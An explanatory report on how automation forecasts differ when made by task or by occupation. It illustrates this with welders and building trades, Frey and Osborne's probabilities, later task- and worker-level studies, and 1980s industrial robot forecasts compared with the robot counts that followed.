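# Forecasting automation by task and by occupation: the record in construction and manufacturing trades

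## What an automation forecast predicts, and at what level of detail

An automation forecast predicts which human work machines will do, how much of it, and sometimes by what year. Economists, engineers and government statisticians have produced such forecasts for decades, first about industrial robots and computers and more recently about AI systems. An occupation-level forecast gives one score, share or date to a whole occupation, such as welders. A task-level forecast makes a separate prediction for each piece of work, such as spot-welding a car body that sits in a fixture. A forecast's granularity is how finely it divides work. Granularity can change the prediction, since most occupations mix work that machines do easily with work they do badly or not at all.

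### One welder's week

An imaginary welder works forty hours a week in a small shop that makes steel railings and frames. On Monday she reads the drawings, grinds the edges of the parts and clamps them in a jig. For the next three days she welds, chips off slag (the crust that some welding processes leave on the metal), checks for gaps and hammers out any bulges. On Friday she climbs a scaffold at a customer's site to repair a bracket.

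At the coarsest level, she holds one of 437,700 American jobs for "welders, cutters, solderers, and brazers", the 2025 national figure in O*NET's *California Employment Trends*. O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, skills and working conditions of each occupation. Michael Handel, a sociologist, describes it as the replacement for the department's older Dictionary of Occupational Titles. According to *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers*, an entry in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career handbook, 61% of these workers were in manufacturing in 2024, 8% worked for specialty contractors and 6% were self-employed. These figures don't show how her work differs from one day to the next.

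Forecasting below the level of an occupation requires a list of its tasks. O*NET's *Welders, Cutters, Solderers, and Brazers* splits the occupation into thirty task statements, and by a rough count only six concern joining metal with heat. Most of the others cover work before and after the weld, such as choosing torch tips and filler rods, degreasing parts, measuring gap allowances, and setting up ladders. O*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 entries across all occupations. Each entry belongs to exactly one occupation, so the same weld made by a boilermaker would fall under a different entry.

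The definition of a task is loose. The research institute Epoch AI's review *Challenges in predicting AI automation* uses the economist David Autor's, "a unit of work activity that produces output". O*NET lists "Weld components in flat, vertical, or overhead positions" as a single task, but for someone designing a machine it is several, because welding a flat seam in a jig has little in common with welding an overhead seam on a scaffold. Robot manufacturers instead count by robot application, the job a robot does, and construction researchers have developed a taxonomy with nine levels.

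Tasks can be broken down further into single motions. Since the 1940s industrial engineers have divided manual work into reaches, grasps, moves and releases, each with a standard time. *Standard data for arc welding* (1975), a booklet from the British research body TWI, then called The Welding Institute, gives times for estimating welding production. Its entries combine a few motions each. Picking up the torch and filler rod and bringing them to the workpiece takes 0.088 minutes (about five seconds), and flipping the head shield up or down takes 0.012 minutes (under one second). The booklet also gives the angle at which to hold the torch (70 to 80 degrees) and, for closed joints, an arc length under three millimetres. This is close to what a robot programmer needs to know, and it suits the work of the three days in the middle of the week rather well. It is harder to see how a standard time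 could cover working out how to get at a bracket on a scaffold.

### Whether a machine can, whether firms buy it, and what happens to jobs

Technical feasibility is whether an existing or expected machine can do the work. Adoption is the machine's actual use in production, measured by units installed or by share of work done. Employment is how many people or hours of work remain after all adjustments. A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

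Epoch AI found that most methods of predicting automation rate whether AI could in principle perform a task, and leave out costs, incentives and how work would be reorganised around AI. Except for surveys that ask experts to name a year, the methods it reviewed give relative ratings and no dates. These ratings are often exposure scores, which measure how much of an occupation's work a technology could affect. A high exposure score for welders does not predict how many robots or welders there will be in 2035.

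A machine may be able to do a shop's welding and still not be worth buying. According to TWI's *Welding costs*, a welder using a hand-held gun with a continuous wire feed (MIG/MAG welding) has the arc burning for 30 to 45% of working time, compared with 80 to 90% for a mechanised version of the same process. But TWI warns that for one-off items and small batches, preparing and setting up the mechanised system may take longer than welding by hand. The railing shop could therefore sensibly decline a machine that welds its joints well, and someone who correctly forecast that machines would be able to make those welds could still be wrong to predict that the shop would buy one.

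Predicting employment from adoption is no safer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, the economist James Bessen (2019) reports that output per hour in American cotton weaving rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold and employment grew quickly. An observer in 1814, when the power loom reached the United States, could have correctly predicted its spread but wrongly concluded that weaving jobs would decline. That conclusion would have been right later. Broadwoven textile mills (cotton and synthetic) employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes the fall partly to trade but mostly to technology and changing demand.

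Employment forecasts can also be correct for reasons unrelated to machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 448,100 welding jobs in 2035, about 2% more than in 2025. To explain a similar projection in its previous edition, the Bureau weighed the need to repair ageing bridges and buildings against automation in manufacturing, which it said might limit demand. If robots spread faster than the Bureau expects and bridge repair also grows faster, the projection could still be correct. The job count itself is also uncertain. The previous edition started from 457,300 jobs in 2024, nearly 20,000 more than the 2025 figure, and that difference is almost twice the growth projected for the whole decade.

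Such counts change partly because workers are reclassified. O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists a separate occupation for people who set up, operate or tend welding machines or robots. If the railing shop buys a robot and its welder learns to run it, the national count of welders falls by one even though nobody has lost a job.

Forecasts about AI have the same gap. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher gave dated odds for particular tasks, including a 50% chance that by mid-2028 an AI system could move a finished article from a word processor to the institute's newsletter and website. The researcher added that making these forecasts did not mean expecting to be out of work by early 2029.

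### From tasks to an occupation

Suppose that a group of tasks takes a share *s* of the hours needed to make one unit of output, and that a machine lets people do those tasks *k* times as fast. The remaining tasks still take 1 − *s* of the old hours and the faster ones now take *s*/*k*, so hours per unit fall by

*s*(1 − 1/*k*).

However large *k* becomes, the saving never exceeds *s*. Computer engineers know the same relation as Amdahl's law.

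Stick welding, in which the welder holds an electrode that burns away and needs replacing, illustrates this limit. The arc typically burns for about 25% of the time it takes to complete a weld, according to TWI's *What typical duty cycles are achieved when arc welding?*. Doubling the speed of the arc therefore saves 12.5% of that time, a tenfold speed-up saves 22.5%, and an arc that worked instantly would save 25%. After the tenfold speed-up, the arc accounts for only about 3% of the remaining time, so improving it further would save very little. The arc's share of a whole working week is smaller still, because TWI's figures do not include set-up and assembly.

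The formula assumes that the untouched tasks take as long as before, which is often false. A mechanised wire feed eliminates electrode changes, so it saves more time than the reduction in arc time alone. A robot may need more accurate parts and someone to program it, which reduces the saving. Epoch AI separates full and partial automation of a task from deskilling, where technology lowers the skill that the task requires. The formula does not capture deskilling, which may change pay without changing hours.

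The bigger practical difficulty is finding *s*. O*NET's *Task Ratings* give the importance, relevance and frequency of tasks in 911 occupations, but not their share of hours. O*NET's *Task Categories* lists seven frequency bands, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". A welder who strikes an arc every hour might spend two minutes or fifty minutes of that hour welding. Anyone adding up O*NET tasks to get a figure for an occupation has to take the hours from another source or assume them.

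Converting a change in hours into a change in jobs also requires the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. In an invented example, a machine removes 30% of the labour hours in each railing, and labour makes up 60% of the price. If we ignore the cost of the machine, hold wages and the length of the working week fixed, and assume the shop passes all its savings on to customers, the price falls by 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. With a constant elasticity *e*, sales become 0.82⁻ᵉ times their old level. Employment becomes 0.70 × 0.82⁻ᵉ times its old level, because each railing still needs 70% of the old hours.

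| Elasticity | Railings sold (before = 100) | Employment (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 77 |
| 1 | 122 | 85 |
| 1.8 | 143 | 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 104 |

Displacement, meaning the hours or jobs a machine removes before any change in output, is 30% in every row, but the effect on employment ranges from a loss of nearly a quarter to a small gain. A forecaster who knew everything about the machine would still not know whether employment would rise or fall.

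In Bessen's model, labour makes up the whole price, so the break-even elasticity is exactly 1, compared with about 1.8 here. He uses the model to explain why cotton employment rose and then fell. While cloth is expensive, many people go without it, so a price cut brings in many new buyers. Once they have clothes and curtains, further cuts increase sales only a little, elasticity drops below 1, and technical progress starts to remove jobs instead of adding them.

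The result of this calculation depends heavily on labour's share of the price, which is usually small for a single occupation. If welders' wages are 5% of the price of a tractor, removing 30% of the welding hours lowers the price by 1.5%. The elasticity would then have to be about 24 to keep every welder employed, which is hardly believable. Growing demand can preserve jobs in an industry whose whole production process gets cheaper, but it offers much less protection to one trade that contributes to a large product, unless the other trades get cheaper at the same time. And since welders make railings, ships and tractors, no single elasticity applies to the whole occupation.

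### What each level could do better in principle

One reason to forecast by task is that firms buy machines for particular tasks, such as spot-welding or loading parts. No one sells a machine that does all thirty tasks on O*NET's list. Epoch AI notes that technology has dramatically changed the daily tasks of secretaries and software engineers, though neither occupation has disappeared. A single score for either occupation would average the tasks that changed with those that did not. A task forecast also tends to be easier to check, provided the task is defined clearly enough for two people to agree on whether a machine has done it.

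That proviso is hard to meet. Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes two pilot studies for the OECD in which experts judged how AI would perform on 13 practical tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. The tasks were far more concrete than a line in O*NET, but the experts still found some of the descriptions ambiguous. Task lists also go out of date as people stop doing some tasks and take on new ones. For example, a list of welding tasks drawn up before robots would not have included robot programming.

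Governments count jobs and wages by occupation, so a forecast of employment at that level can be checked against records. Rules and training are also tied to occupations. Some American states and localities require welders to hold a licence, and some employers require certification for particular jobs. These requirements can slow a machine's adoption or protect the people it would replace, but a list of physical tasks leaves them out.

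One person also does all the tasks in a job. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the difficulty of separating tasks from the work around them as one reason why AI has left many short tasks unautomated, even where models manage tasks of that length in tests. Tasks are similarly linked in economists' O-ring models, where the value of each depends on how well people do the others. In the railing shop, the savings from a machine depend partly on the number of welders. A machine that takes over a quarter of the hours of eight welders might let the owner manage with six. If there is only one welder, she still has to come in to clamp the parts, inspect the joints and go out to the scaffold on Friday. Unless the shop finds other work for the hours the machine frees, it pays for both the machine and her full week.

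## How modern occupation scores and task scores are built

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), one of the most quoted automation forecasts, estimated the probability that computers and computer-controlled machines could take over each of 702 American occupations. Welders got 0.94, a single number for everything the railing-shop welder does in a week. The paper's headline estimate, that 47% of American employment was at high risk, drew replies from economists who thought forecasts should start from tasks.

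These scores are now dated. Frey and Osborne expected social tasks to stay hard for machines, partly because chat programs kept failing to pass for human in an annual contest, and that judgement has held up poorly. The methods matter more than the predictions because newer scores for language models reuse many of the same parts.

### Seventy labels and nine ratings

Frey and Osborne's forecast began with a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O*NET's tasks and job descriptions for 70 occupations and labelled each occupation 1 (automatable) or 0 (not), without rating individual tasks. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought that "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do every one of its tasks, given enough data. They tried to allow for tasks that people could simplify before automating them, and they labelled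 only the occupations they felt most confident about. By a count of their paper's appendix, 37 occupations got a 1 and 33 got a 0.

Frey and Osborne used O*NET's numerical ratings to extend the labels to other occupations. They argued that three kinds of work would hold automation back, and chose nine ratings to represent them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence. Most of the ratings describe the level of ability a job needs. For example, screwing in a light bulb takes a low level of manual dexterity, packing oranges into crates at speed takes a medium level, and open-heart surgery takes a high level.

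Each occupation thus becomes a list of nine numbers, *x*. The classifier assumes that every occupation has a hidden score *f*(*x*), and converts it to a probability with the logistic function:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶠ).

A hidden score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 2.75 gives 0.94. To estimate *f*, Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes the hidden scores of two occupations similar when their ratings are similar. The version they chose measures similarity as

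*k*(*x*, *x*′) = σ² exp(−|*x* − *x*′|² / 2ℓ²),

where |*x* − *x*′| is the distance between the two lists of ratings, and σ and ℓ are constants. An occupation whose ratings lie close to those of several occupations marked 1 gets a high probability. One that resembles none of the 70 drifts towards 0.5.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labels and having it predict the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. On average, it had an 89% chance of ranking a randomly chosen occupation marked 1 above a randomly chosen occupation marked 0, compared with 83% for a simpler linear model. These results show that the classifier reproduced the experts' opinions well, but not that the opinions were right. The test occupations also came from the 70 that the experts had found easy, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles harder cases. Frey and Osborne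 thought that using only confident labels would reduce bias. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* argues that this merely selects the jobs on which everyone agrees, and that everyone may be wrong in the same direction.

The final run allowed for mistakes in the labels, so the classifier's probabilities could contradict them. With 0.5 as the dividing line, this happened for six of the 70 labels. Surveyors were labelled 1 but received a probability of 0.38, and waiters were labelled 0 but received 0.94. American Action Forum cites the waiters' score as a reason to distrust the method, while Frey and Osborne intended such reversals as corrections. The waiters' score looks more like an error, because none of the nine ratings covers carrying plates through a crowded room.

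Frey and Osborne classed every occupation that scored above 0.7 as high risk and added up the jobs, which came to 47% of employment. The 702 occupations employed about 138 million people in 2010, so about 65 million were in high-risk jobs. Another 19% of employment scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% scored below 0.3. Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many of them machines would actually replace. Their calculation leaves out wages, machine prices and regulation.

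They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, which the method does not really support. The welders' 0.94 is the estimated probability that the occupation belongs in the automatable class. It is not an estimate of when welding will be automated, and it does not mean that machines could do 94% of a welder's tasks.

### The scores for welders, assemblers and building trades

Frey and Osborne gave these probabilities for the trades most relevant to this report. They were confident enough to label only two of these trades by hand.

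| Occupation | Probability | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 0.15 | none |
| Plumbers, pipefitters and steamfitters | 0.35 | 0 |
| Welding-machine setters and operators | 0.61 | none |
| Tapers (who seal joints between plasterboard sheets) | 0.62 | none |
| Carpenters | 0.72 | none |
| Drywall and ceiling tile installers | 0.79 | none |
| Aircraft structure and systems assemblers | 0.79 | none |
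| Engine and other machine assemblers | 0.82 | none |
| Bricklayers and blocklayers | 0.82 | none |
| Plasterers and stucco masons | 0.84 | none |
| Welders, cutters, solderers and brazers | 0.94 | none |
| Electrical and electronic equipment assemblers | 0.95 | 1 |
| Team assemblers | 0.97 | none |

Only two of the 70 labelled occupations were building trades, plumbers (0) and sheet-metal workers (1). The scores for plasterers, bricklayers, carpenters and electricians are therefore extrapolated from a sample of mostly office, care, sales and driving jobs.

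Frey and Osborne gave plasterers a 0.84 probability of automation, which looks odd because plastering takes skilled hands and their study treats dexterity as an obstacle to automation. They had also concluded from a review of robotics that the main problems of perception and manipulation were unlikely to be fully solved within a decade or two. The average ratings for each risk group suggest an explanation. Manual dexterity averaged 22 in the low-risk group and 36 in the high-risk group, the opposite of what would be expected if dexterity protected jobs, while persuasion averaged 48 in the low-risk group and 32 in the high-risk group. The low-risk group includes many managers, teachers and health professionals, who need social skills more than manual ones. The averages don't show exactly how the classifier used each rating, but it seems to have separated safe from unsafe occupations mainly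 by their social and creative demands.

Frey and Osborne attributed the high scores in construction to prefabrication, which moves work from an irregular site to a factory where conditions vary less. The mechanism is plausible, and they cite its spread in Japan. But none of the nine ratings measures how easily a trade's work could move to a factory, so prefabrication could affect a trade's score only through the experts' labels.

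Electricians score 0.15 and their helpers 0.74, and there is no simple way to find out why, because the classifier does not divide a probability into contributions from the nine ratings. All four kinds of assembler in the table score between 0.79 and 0.97, so the scores are little help to a factory owner deciding what to automate first. Carpenters, at 0.72, are only just above the high-risk cut-off, and raising it to 0.75 would remove every American carpenter from the 47% counted as high-risk.

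### From occupations to individual workers

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adult skills in which workers also report how often they do tasks such as selling, reading manuals or using their hands.

Like O*NET, the survey records how often workers do each task but not how many hours they spend on it. Arntz and colleagues converted the answers into numbers (1/7 for "less than once a week", 1/30 for "less than once a month"), divided each number by the worker's total, and treated the results as shares of working time. If a worker fills in one form every day and grinds steel for the rest of the day, this method assigns equal shares of time to both tasks.

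They then used Frey and Osborne's probabilities as the measure of automatability that the tasks would predict. The survey identifies occupations only in broad groups, so several of the 702 probabilities could apply to each American worker. They dealt with this in three steps.

1. Give all of a worker's possible probabilities equal weight, and fit a regression that predicts them from tasks and other characteristics.
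2. Compare the prediction for each worker with the possible probabilities, and give more weight to those closest to it.
3. Fit the regression again with the new weights, and repeat until the weights stop changing.

The fitted regression produced a score for each worker. 9% of American workers scored 70% or more. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9%, with a range from 6% to 12%.

*Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017) later gave a fairer comparison. With other things held equal, accounting for the variety of tasks within occupations lowered the share of American jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%. The rest of the apparent fall from 47%, about nine points, must have some other cause, such as the survey sample or its broad occupation groups.

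Arntz and colleagues attribute the lower figure to hard-to-automate tasks within supposedly high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne give bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople have a probability of 0.92, but only 4% work without either. An article from the think tank Policy Network adds that workers seem to specialise in different niches of their profession that machines cannot easily fill.

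The regression supports this explanation less than one might expect. Cooperating with others has an estimated weight of −0.008, so it can change a worker's score by less than one percentage point. Selling has a large positive weight, so jobs with more selling score as more automatable, even though shop assistants' contact with customers was one of the examples of work that is hard to automate. The tasks that lower the score most are presenting, reading books, influencing people and programming.

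Regression itself also causes part of the fall. Predictions from a regression usually vary less than the data it fits, because they leave out the variation it cannot explain. If the survey answers had no connection with automatability, every worker would get the same average score. The average American score was 38% (a different quantity from the 38% high-risk share above), so nobody would come near 70% and the high-risk share would be zero. A low share is therefore weak evidence that people in risky occupations do safe tasks, since it could also result from tasks predicting the original scores poorly. Arntz and colleagues found that scores moved away from both extremes, which would happen in either case.

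The 9% is not an independent estimate of what machines can do, because Arntz and colleagues estimated the weight of each task from Frey and Osborne's occupation scores, which came from the 70 labels. No expert judged whether a machine could do tasks like selling, presenting or using fingers or hands. Using fingers or hands has a positive weight because workers who do more of it tend to be in occupations that already had high scores. If those scores were too high for manual trades, the error carried over into the task weights.

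The survey also describes the work of a welder or a plasterer rather coarsely. Only two of the 25 or so tasks in the regression are physical: using fingers or hands, and working physically for a long time. O*NET divides a welder's work far more finely, into thirty statements. The survey gave Arntz and colleagues more detail about workers but less about their work. A welder who feeds a jig and one who repairs brackets on a scaffold could give identical answers about using their hands. Their scores would still differ if one had a degree or a higher income, because the regression includes both, although neither affects whether a robot can make the weld.

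Their argument against copying one country's occupation scores to another is stronger. Brzeski and Burk had applied the American probabilities to German occupations and found 59% of jobs at risk, whereas Arntz and colleagues put 12% of German workers in the high-risk group. In Austria the high-risk share was 3.2 points above the American one, and the mix of occupations explained none of the gap. Austrians and Americans in the same broad occupation groups differed in their tasks, education or other characteristics. A method that gives everyone in an occupation the same score would miss these differences.

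### Rating activities for machine learning

In *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018) considered only machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following a programmer's rules. They scored work with a rubric, a fixed list of 23 statements about what makes an activity suitable for machine learning. One statement concerns whether it matters that people believe a human produced the output. The criteria came from interviews with leading machine-learning experts, according to *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market*, a later paper that uses the same scores.

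Ordinary raters recruited online then applied it. According to the slides *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, ten people scored each of 2,059 "detailed work activities" on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A detailed work activity is an O*NET description broad enough for several occupations to share, so a welder and a boilermaker who do the same thing can receive the same rating for it. The researchers extended the ratings to about 18,000 tasks and to 950 occupations, weighting each task by its importance rather than by the hours spent on it.

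Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that it could fully automate few occupations. Realising its potential usually meant redesigning jobs. They also found that it affects different occupations than earlier waves of automation did. Epoch AI's review lists examples from both ends of the suitability scale, and the table compares these with Frey and Osborne's probabilities for the same or closest occupation.

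| Occupation | Suitability for machine learning | Frey and Osborne's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Brokerage clerks | high | 0.98 |
| Credit authorisers | high | 0.97 |
| Mechanical drafters | high | 0.68 |
| Concierges | high | 0.21 |
| Morticians | high | 0.20 |
| Plasterers and masons | low | 0.84 |
| Public address announcers | low | 0.72 |
| Massage therapists | low | 0.54 |
| Animal scientists | low | 0.06 |
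| Archaeologists | low | 0.01 |

The clerks score high on both measures and the scientists low on both, but the order of concierges and plasterers reverses from one measure to the other. Concierges were even among the occupations the Oxford experts had confidently marked 0.

Researchers can also label tasks directly and keep the labels at the task level. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Occupations to Tasks*, had five experts sort task statements into those machines could fully take over, those they could partly take over, and those they were unlikely to affect. The experts put 1,594 of 5,060 O*NET statements, or 32%, in the first group. The researchers then trained BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of words in context, to predict the label from a statement's wording. The model was right about four times in five on statements from three databases. They concluded that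 25.1% of O*NET's occupations were at substantial risk.

These labels do not depend on the 70 Oxford labels, although the experts used a similar list of obstacles, including dexterity, creativity and social interaction. The classifier uses only each task's wording, so it gives the same label to easy and hard welds that O*NET lists as one task. The 25.1% is a share of occupations, regardless of how many people each employs, so it can't be compared directly with 47% of employment or 9% of workers.

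### Why one trade can score both high and low

The two verdicts on plasterers are compatible. Frey and Osborne considered all computer-controlled equipment, including robots, and allowed for changes in the work itself. The rubric covers only machine learning. According to *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, most recent progress in that field involves learning to map a set of inputs to a set of outputs. Software that does this can approve a loan application, but it needs a robot to spread plaster on a wall. Someone could reasonably expect factory-made panels to replace much plastering while expecting machine learning to contribute very little.

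The questions differ too, because the Oxford experts asked whether equipment could do all of an occupation's tasks, while the rubric averages over tasks. The cut-offs aren't comparable either, since 0.84 is above a fixed threshold and "among the least suitable" is a rank. If most occupations had similar suitability scores, a trade could rank near the bottom with a score only slightly below average.

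The railing-shop welder's score can depend heavily on the question and the cut-off. Suppose everyone agrees that machines could do 50% of her work on Monday, 90% from Tuesday to Thursday and 10% on Friday. Averaged by her hours, her score is 66%. If the forecaster asks what share of her time falls on days when machines could do most of the work, it is 60%. If the forecaster asks whether machines could do all of her work, it is 0.

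A second welder, in a car plant, has a whole week that resembles those middle three days, and he scores 90%. If there are equal numbers of each kind of welder, the occupation averages 78%. With a 70% cut-off, an occupation-level forecast then puts every welder at high risk, while a forecast for individual workers puts half of them there. If nine in ten welders work in railing shops, the average falls to 68%, so the occupation-level forecast puts no welders at high risk, while the worker-level forecast still puts 10% there. Greater detail can therefore raise or lower the share of workers counted as high risk, even when estimates of what machines can do stay the same.

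Published scores rarely allow a clean comparison. Epoch AI put several measures on a common scale and compared them across O*NET occupations. The two most closely correlated AI-focused measures were the suitability rubric and a measure by Felten and colleagues, which links progress on AI benchmarks to the abilities each occupation requires. Each explained only 8% of the variance in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other AI-focused measures, including one Webb built from patent texts, were uncorrelated.

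Those measures differ in technology and method as well as in level of detail, so their disagreement can't be attributed to detail. A survey by Duckworth and colleagues suggests that the technology matters a good deal. It asked 156 experts which tasks were already automatable by any means and, like the rubric, analysed the answers by work activity. Epoch AI found that the survey's results agreed fairly closely with an older index of routine work and tended less than the AI-focused measures to give high scores to well-paid occupations. The survey and the rubric thus produced different patterns at a similar level of detail. Without data on later automation, Epoch AI could not tell whether some measures were more accurate or whether each captured a different part of AI's effects.

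The fall from 38% to 9% is the closest we have to a controlled comparison, because both figures rest on the same 70 labels. But the finer forecast also added a regression and data on workers' education and incomes, and it described physical work more crudely. To isolate the effect of granularity, the same experts would have to judge the same technology on the same date, once by task and once by occupation, using the same working hours and cut-off. Both forecasts would then have to be checked against what firms adopted. Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecast gave a horizon of "a decade or two", which ends between 2023 and 2033.

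## Factory robot forecasts of the early 1980s compared with the outcome

Two older forecasts of factory automation have passed their target dates. In *The Impacts of Industrial Robots*, Ayres and Miller (1981) estimated, occupation by occupation, what share of factory jobs robots could do. In *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, Hunt and Hunt (1983) forecast how many robots American factories would have by 1990 for welding, painting and other applications, and used that to estimate how many jobs the robots would eliminate.

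Both pairs wrote about the same machines. A robot then was usually an arm fixed in one place that repeated a stored sequence of movements, without sight or touch. It failed if a part was out of place, so it needed a structured setting, meaning a workplace arranged so that parts arrived in known positions. Hunt and Hunt estimated that American factories had 6,800 to 7,000 such robots at the end of 1982.

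### What robot users thought robots could do

In April 1981, Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie-Mellon University surveyed companies that used robots and got 16 responses, some of them incomplete. They asked about simple robots, the kind already on sale, and about robots with rudimentary senses, which were mostly still in laboratories. The averages give more weight to larger firms.

| Occupation | Jobs simple robots could do: average (range) | Jobs robots with sensors could do: average (range) |
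|---|---|---|
| Production painters | 44% (30–100%) | 66% (50–100%) |
| Drill press operators | 30% (25–50%) | 65% (60–75%) |
| Welders and flamecutters | 27% (10–60%) | 49% (10–90%) |
| Inspectors | 13% (5–25%) | 35% (5–60%) |
| Assemblers | 10% (3–20%) | 30% (20–50%) |

The ranges are very wide. One firm thought simple robots could do 10% of welding jobs, and another thought they could do 60%. Ayres and Miller attributed this to the different requirements of similar jobs in different industries, and to each firm's products, the length of its production runs and its managers' experience with robots. To the extent that they were right about the jobs, the estimates differed more because the firms' welders did different work than because the firms disagreed about what robots could do. A company that spot-welds thousands of identical panels and a company that makes large one-off tanks could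 both have answered accurately. The average would then depend heavily on which companies replied, and only 16 did.

Ayres and Miller estimated from these answers that simple robots could eventually replace about one million operatives (semi-skilled workers such as welders, assemblers and machine operators) in American manufacturing. Robots with sensors could replace three million of the eight million operatives. They thought this would take "at least twenty years" and gave no figure for any year in between. They also wrote that it was "conceivable" that more sophisticated robots would replace almost all operative jobs in manufacturing by 2025.

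### The objection to potential without a date

Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, of the W. E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan, thought this was the wrong kind of number for making policy. Ayres and Miller had criticised vocational schools, a federal training programme and the government's occupational forecasters for ignoring the jobs of the future. Hunt and Hunt replied that an estimate of what robots might do at some undefined time could not prove that schools were teaching obsolete skills, and that planners needed to know what would probably happen by a definite date. They also doubted that production methods were as uniform across industries, firm sizes and products as the estimates implied, but considered this a minor complaint.

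Ayres and Miller have a reasonable defence, because they described the displacement as potential and because training has to last for a working life. They pointed out that between two thirds and three quarters of operatives and labourers in 1980 were under 45, so most would still be of working age in 2000. Someone who took a welding course at 20 in 1981 would be 64 in 2025. A rough idea of the distant future is useful to that person, but much less useful to a college deciding how many welding places to offer next year.

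### From robots to jobs

Hunt and Hunt first made low and high forecasts of the number of robots in each of five applications, separately for car plants and for the rest of manufacturing. Their interviews with manufacturers and users suggested that one robot replaces one worker per shift. They assumed two shifts a day, so each robot removed two jobs. They then divided the jobs removed by the number of people in the matching occupation in 1980.

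The forecast for welding was 3,200 to 4,100 robots in car plants and 5,500 to 10,000 elsewhere by 1990, or 8,700 to 14,100 in total. If each robot replaced two workers, robots would displace 17,400 to 28,200 of the 400,629 welders and flamecutters in American manufacturing, or 4 to 7%. In car plants, they would remove 6,400 to 8,200 of 41,159 welding jobs, or 15 to 20%.

| Application | Robots in 1990 | Jobs removed | Share of matching occupation, all manufacturing | Share in car plants |
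|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine loading | 22,500–42,000 | 45,000–84,000 | 4–8% | 12–20% |
| Assembly | 9,200–23,800 | 18,400–47,600 | 1–3% | 5–10% |
| Welding | 8,700–14,100 | 17,400–28,200 | 4–7% | 15–20% |
| Painting | 5,000–8,000 | 10,000–16,000 | 9–15% | 27–37% |
| Other | 4,600–12,100 | 9,200–24,200 | – | – |
| Total | 50,000–100,000 | 100,000–200,000 | – | – |

The displaced jobs total 1 to 2% of all operatives and labourers, assuming output stays at its 1980 level. Hunt and Hunt did not expect many layoffs, because workers leave car plants voluntarily and the firms could leave those jobs unfilled.

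Hunt and Hunt forecast that only 15 to 20% of car-plant welders would lose their jobs, even though carmakers were already giving robots the spot welding on their assembly lines. They explained that the official category also covers people who weld other things, and that the official car industry includes many small parts makers, which they did not expect to buy robots before 1990. They had forecast robots by application but had to count workers by occupation, because the government did. The matching was rough in other trades too. A painting robot might remove the job of someone who carries parts to the paint booth, but the table counts this as a painter's job lost.

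The two-jobs rule is also an approximation. William Tanner and William Adolfson, who studied robots in car plants for the US Department of Transportation, estimated that each robot replaced 0.9 workers and that newly installed robots would each replace 1.2 by 1990. Some carmakers also kept one or two spare robots, which replaced no workers, at the end of a welding line in case another broke down.

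### Where the number of robots came from

Hunt and Hunt had more information about car plants than about anywhere else, because the carmakers had announced their plans. General Motors had 302 robots in 1980 and intended to have 14,000 by 1990. Of these, 5,000 would do assembly, up from 17.

For other industries, Hunt and Hunt drew on interviews and on forecasts by people close to the robot business. One was a Delphi forecast, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds in the hope that their opinions converge. Donald Smith and Richard Wilson ran it for the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers, with 36 to 60 participants, mostly from companies that used robots. Hunt and Hunt calculated that its answers implied about 150,000 American robots by 1990. The trade association expected 75,000 to 100,000.

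Hunt and Hunt made a lower forecast because they doubted that firms could buy and run robots that quickly. One company told them it had advertised for a graduate engineer with robotics experience and received only one application from someone who had it. They also thought small firms would not risk their existence on a robot.

Cost was another obstacle. The Michigan experts said firms wanted a robot to pay for itself in two to three years, and they expected this period to stay the same or get shorter. Tanner and Adolfson put the cost of installing one machine-loading robot at $125,000, so a factory had to save roughly $42,000 to $63,000 a year, plus the cost of maintenance. If the robot replaced one worker on each of two shifts, it had to save $21,000 to $31,000 per worker. With one shift, the whole saving had to come from one job. The railing shop, with its single welder, would have had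 little chance of recovering the cost in time. Lower robot prices would not have helped much, since the robot itself cost $55,000 and halving its price would have cut the total by only 22%.

Hunt and Hunt chose their figures by judgement, without using an equation, after reading the plans and the other forecasts and allowing for the obstacles.

### How many robots there were

The Associated Press reported in September 1991 that the United States had 37,000 industrial robots (*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*). That is 26% below Hunt and Hunt's lowest figure for 1990 and less than half the lowest trade forecast they cited. *Programmable Automation Industries* (US Congress, Office of Technology Assessment, 1984) had found that estimates for 1990 generally ran from 50,000 to 150,000, so the whole range was too high.

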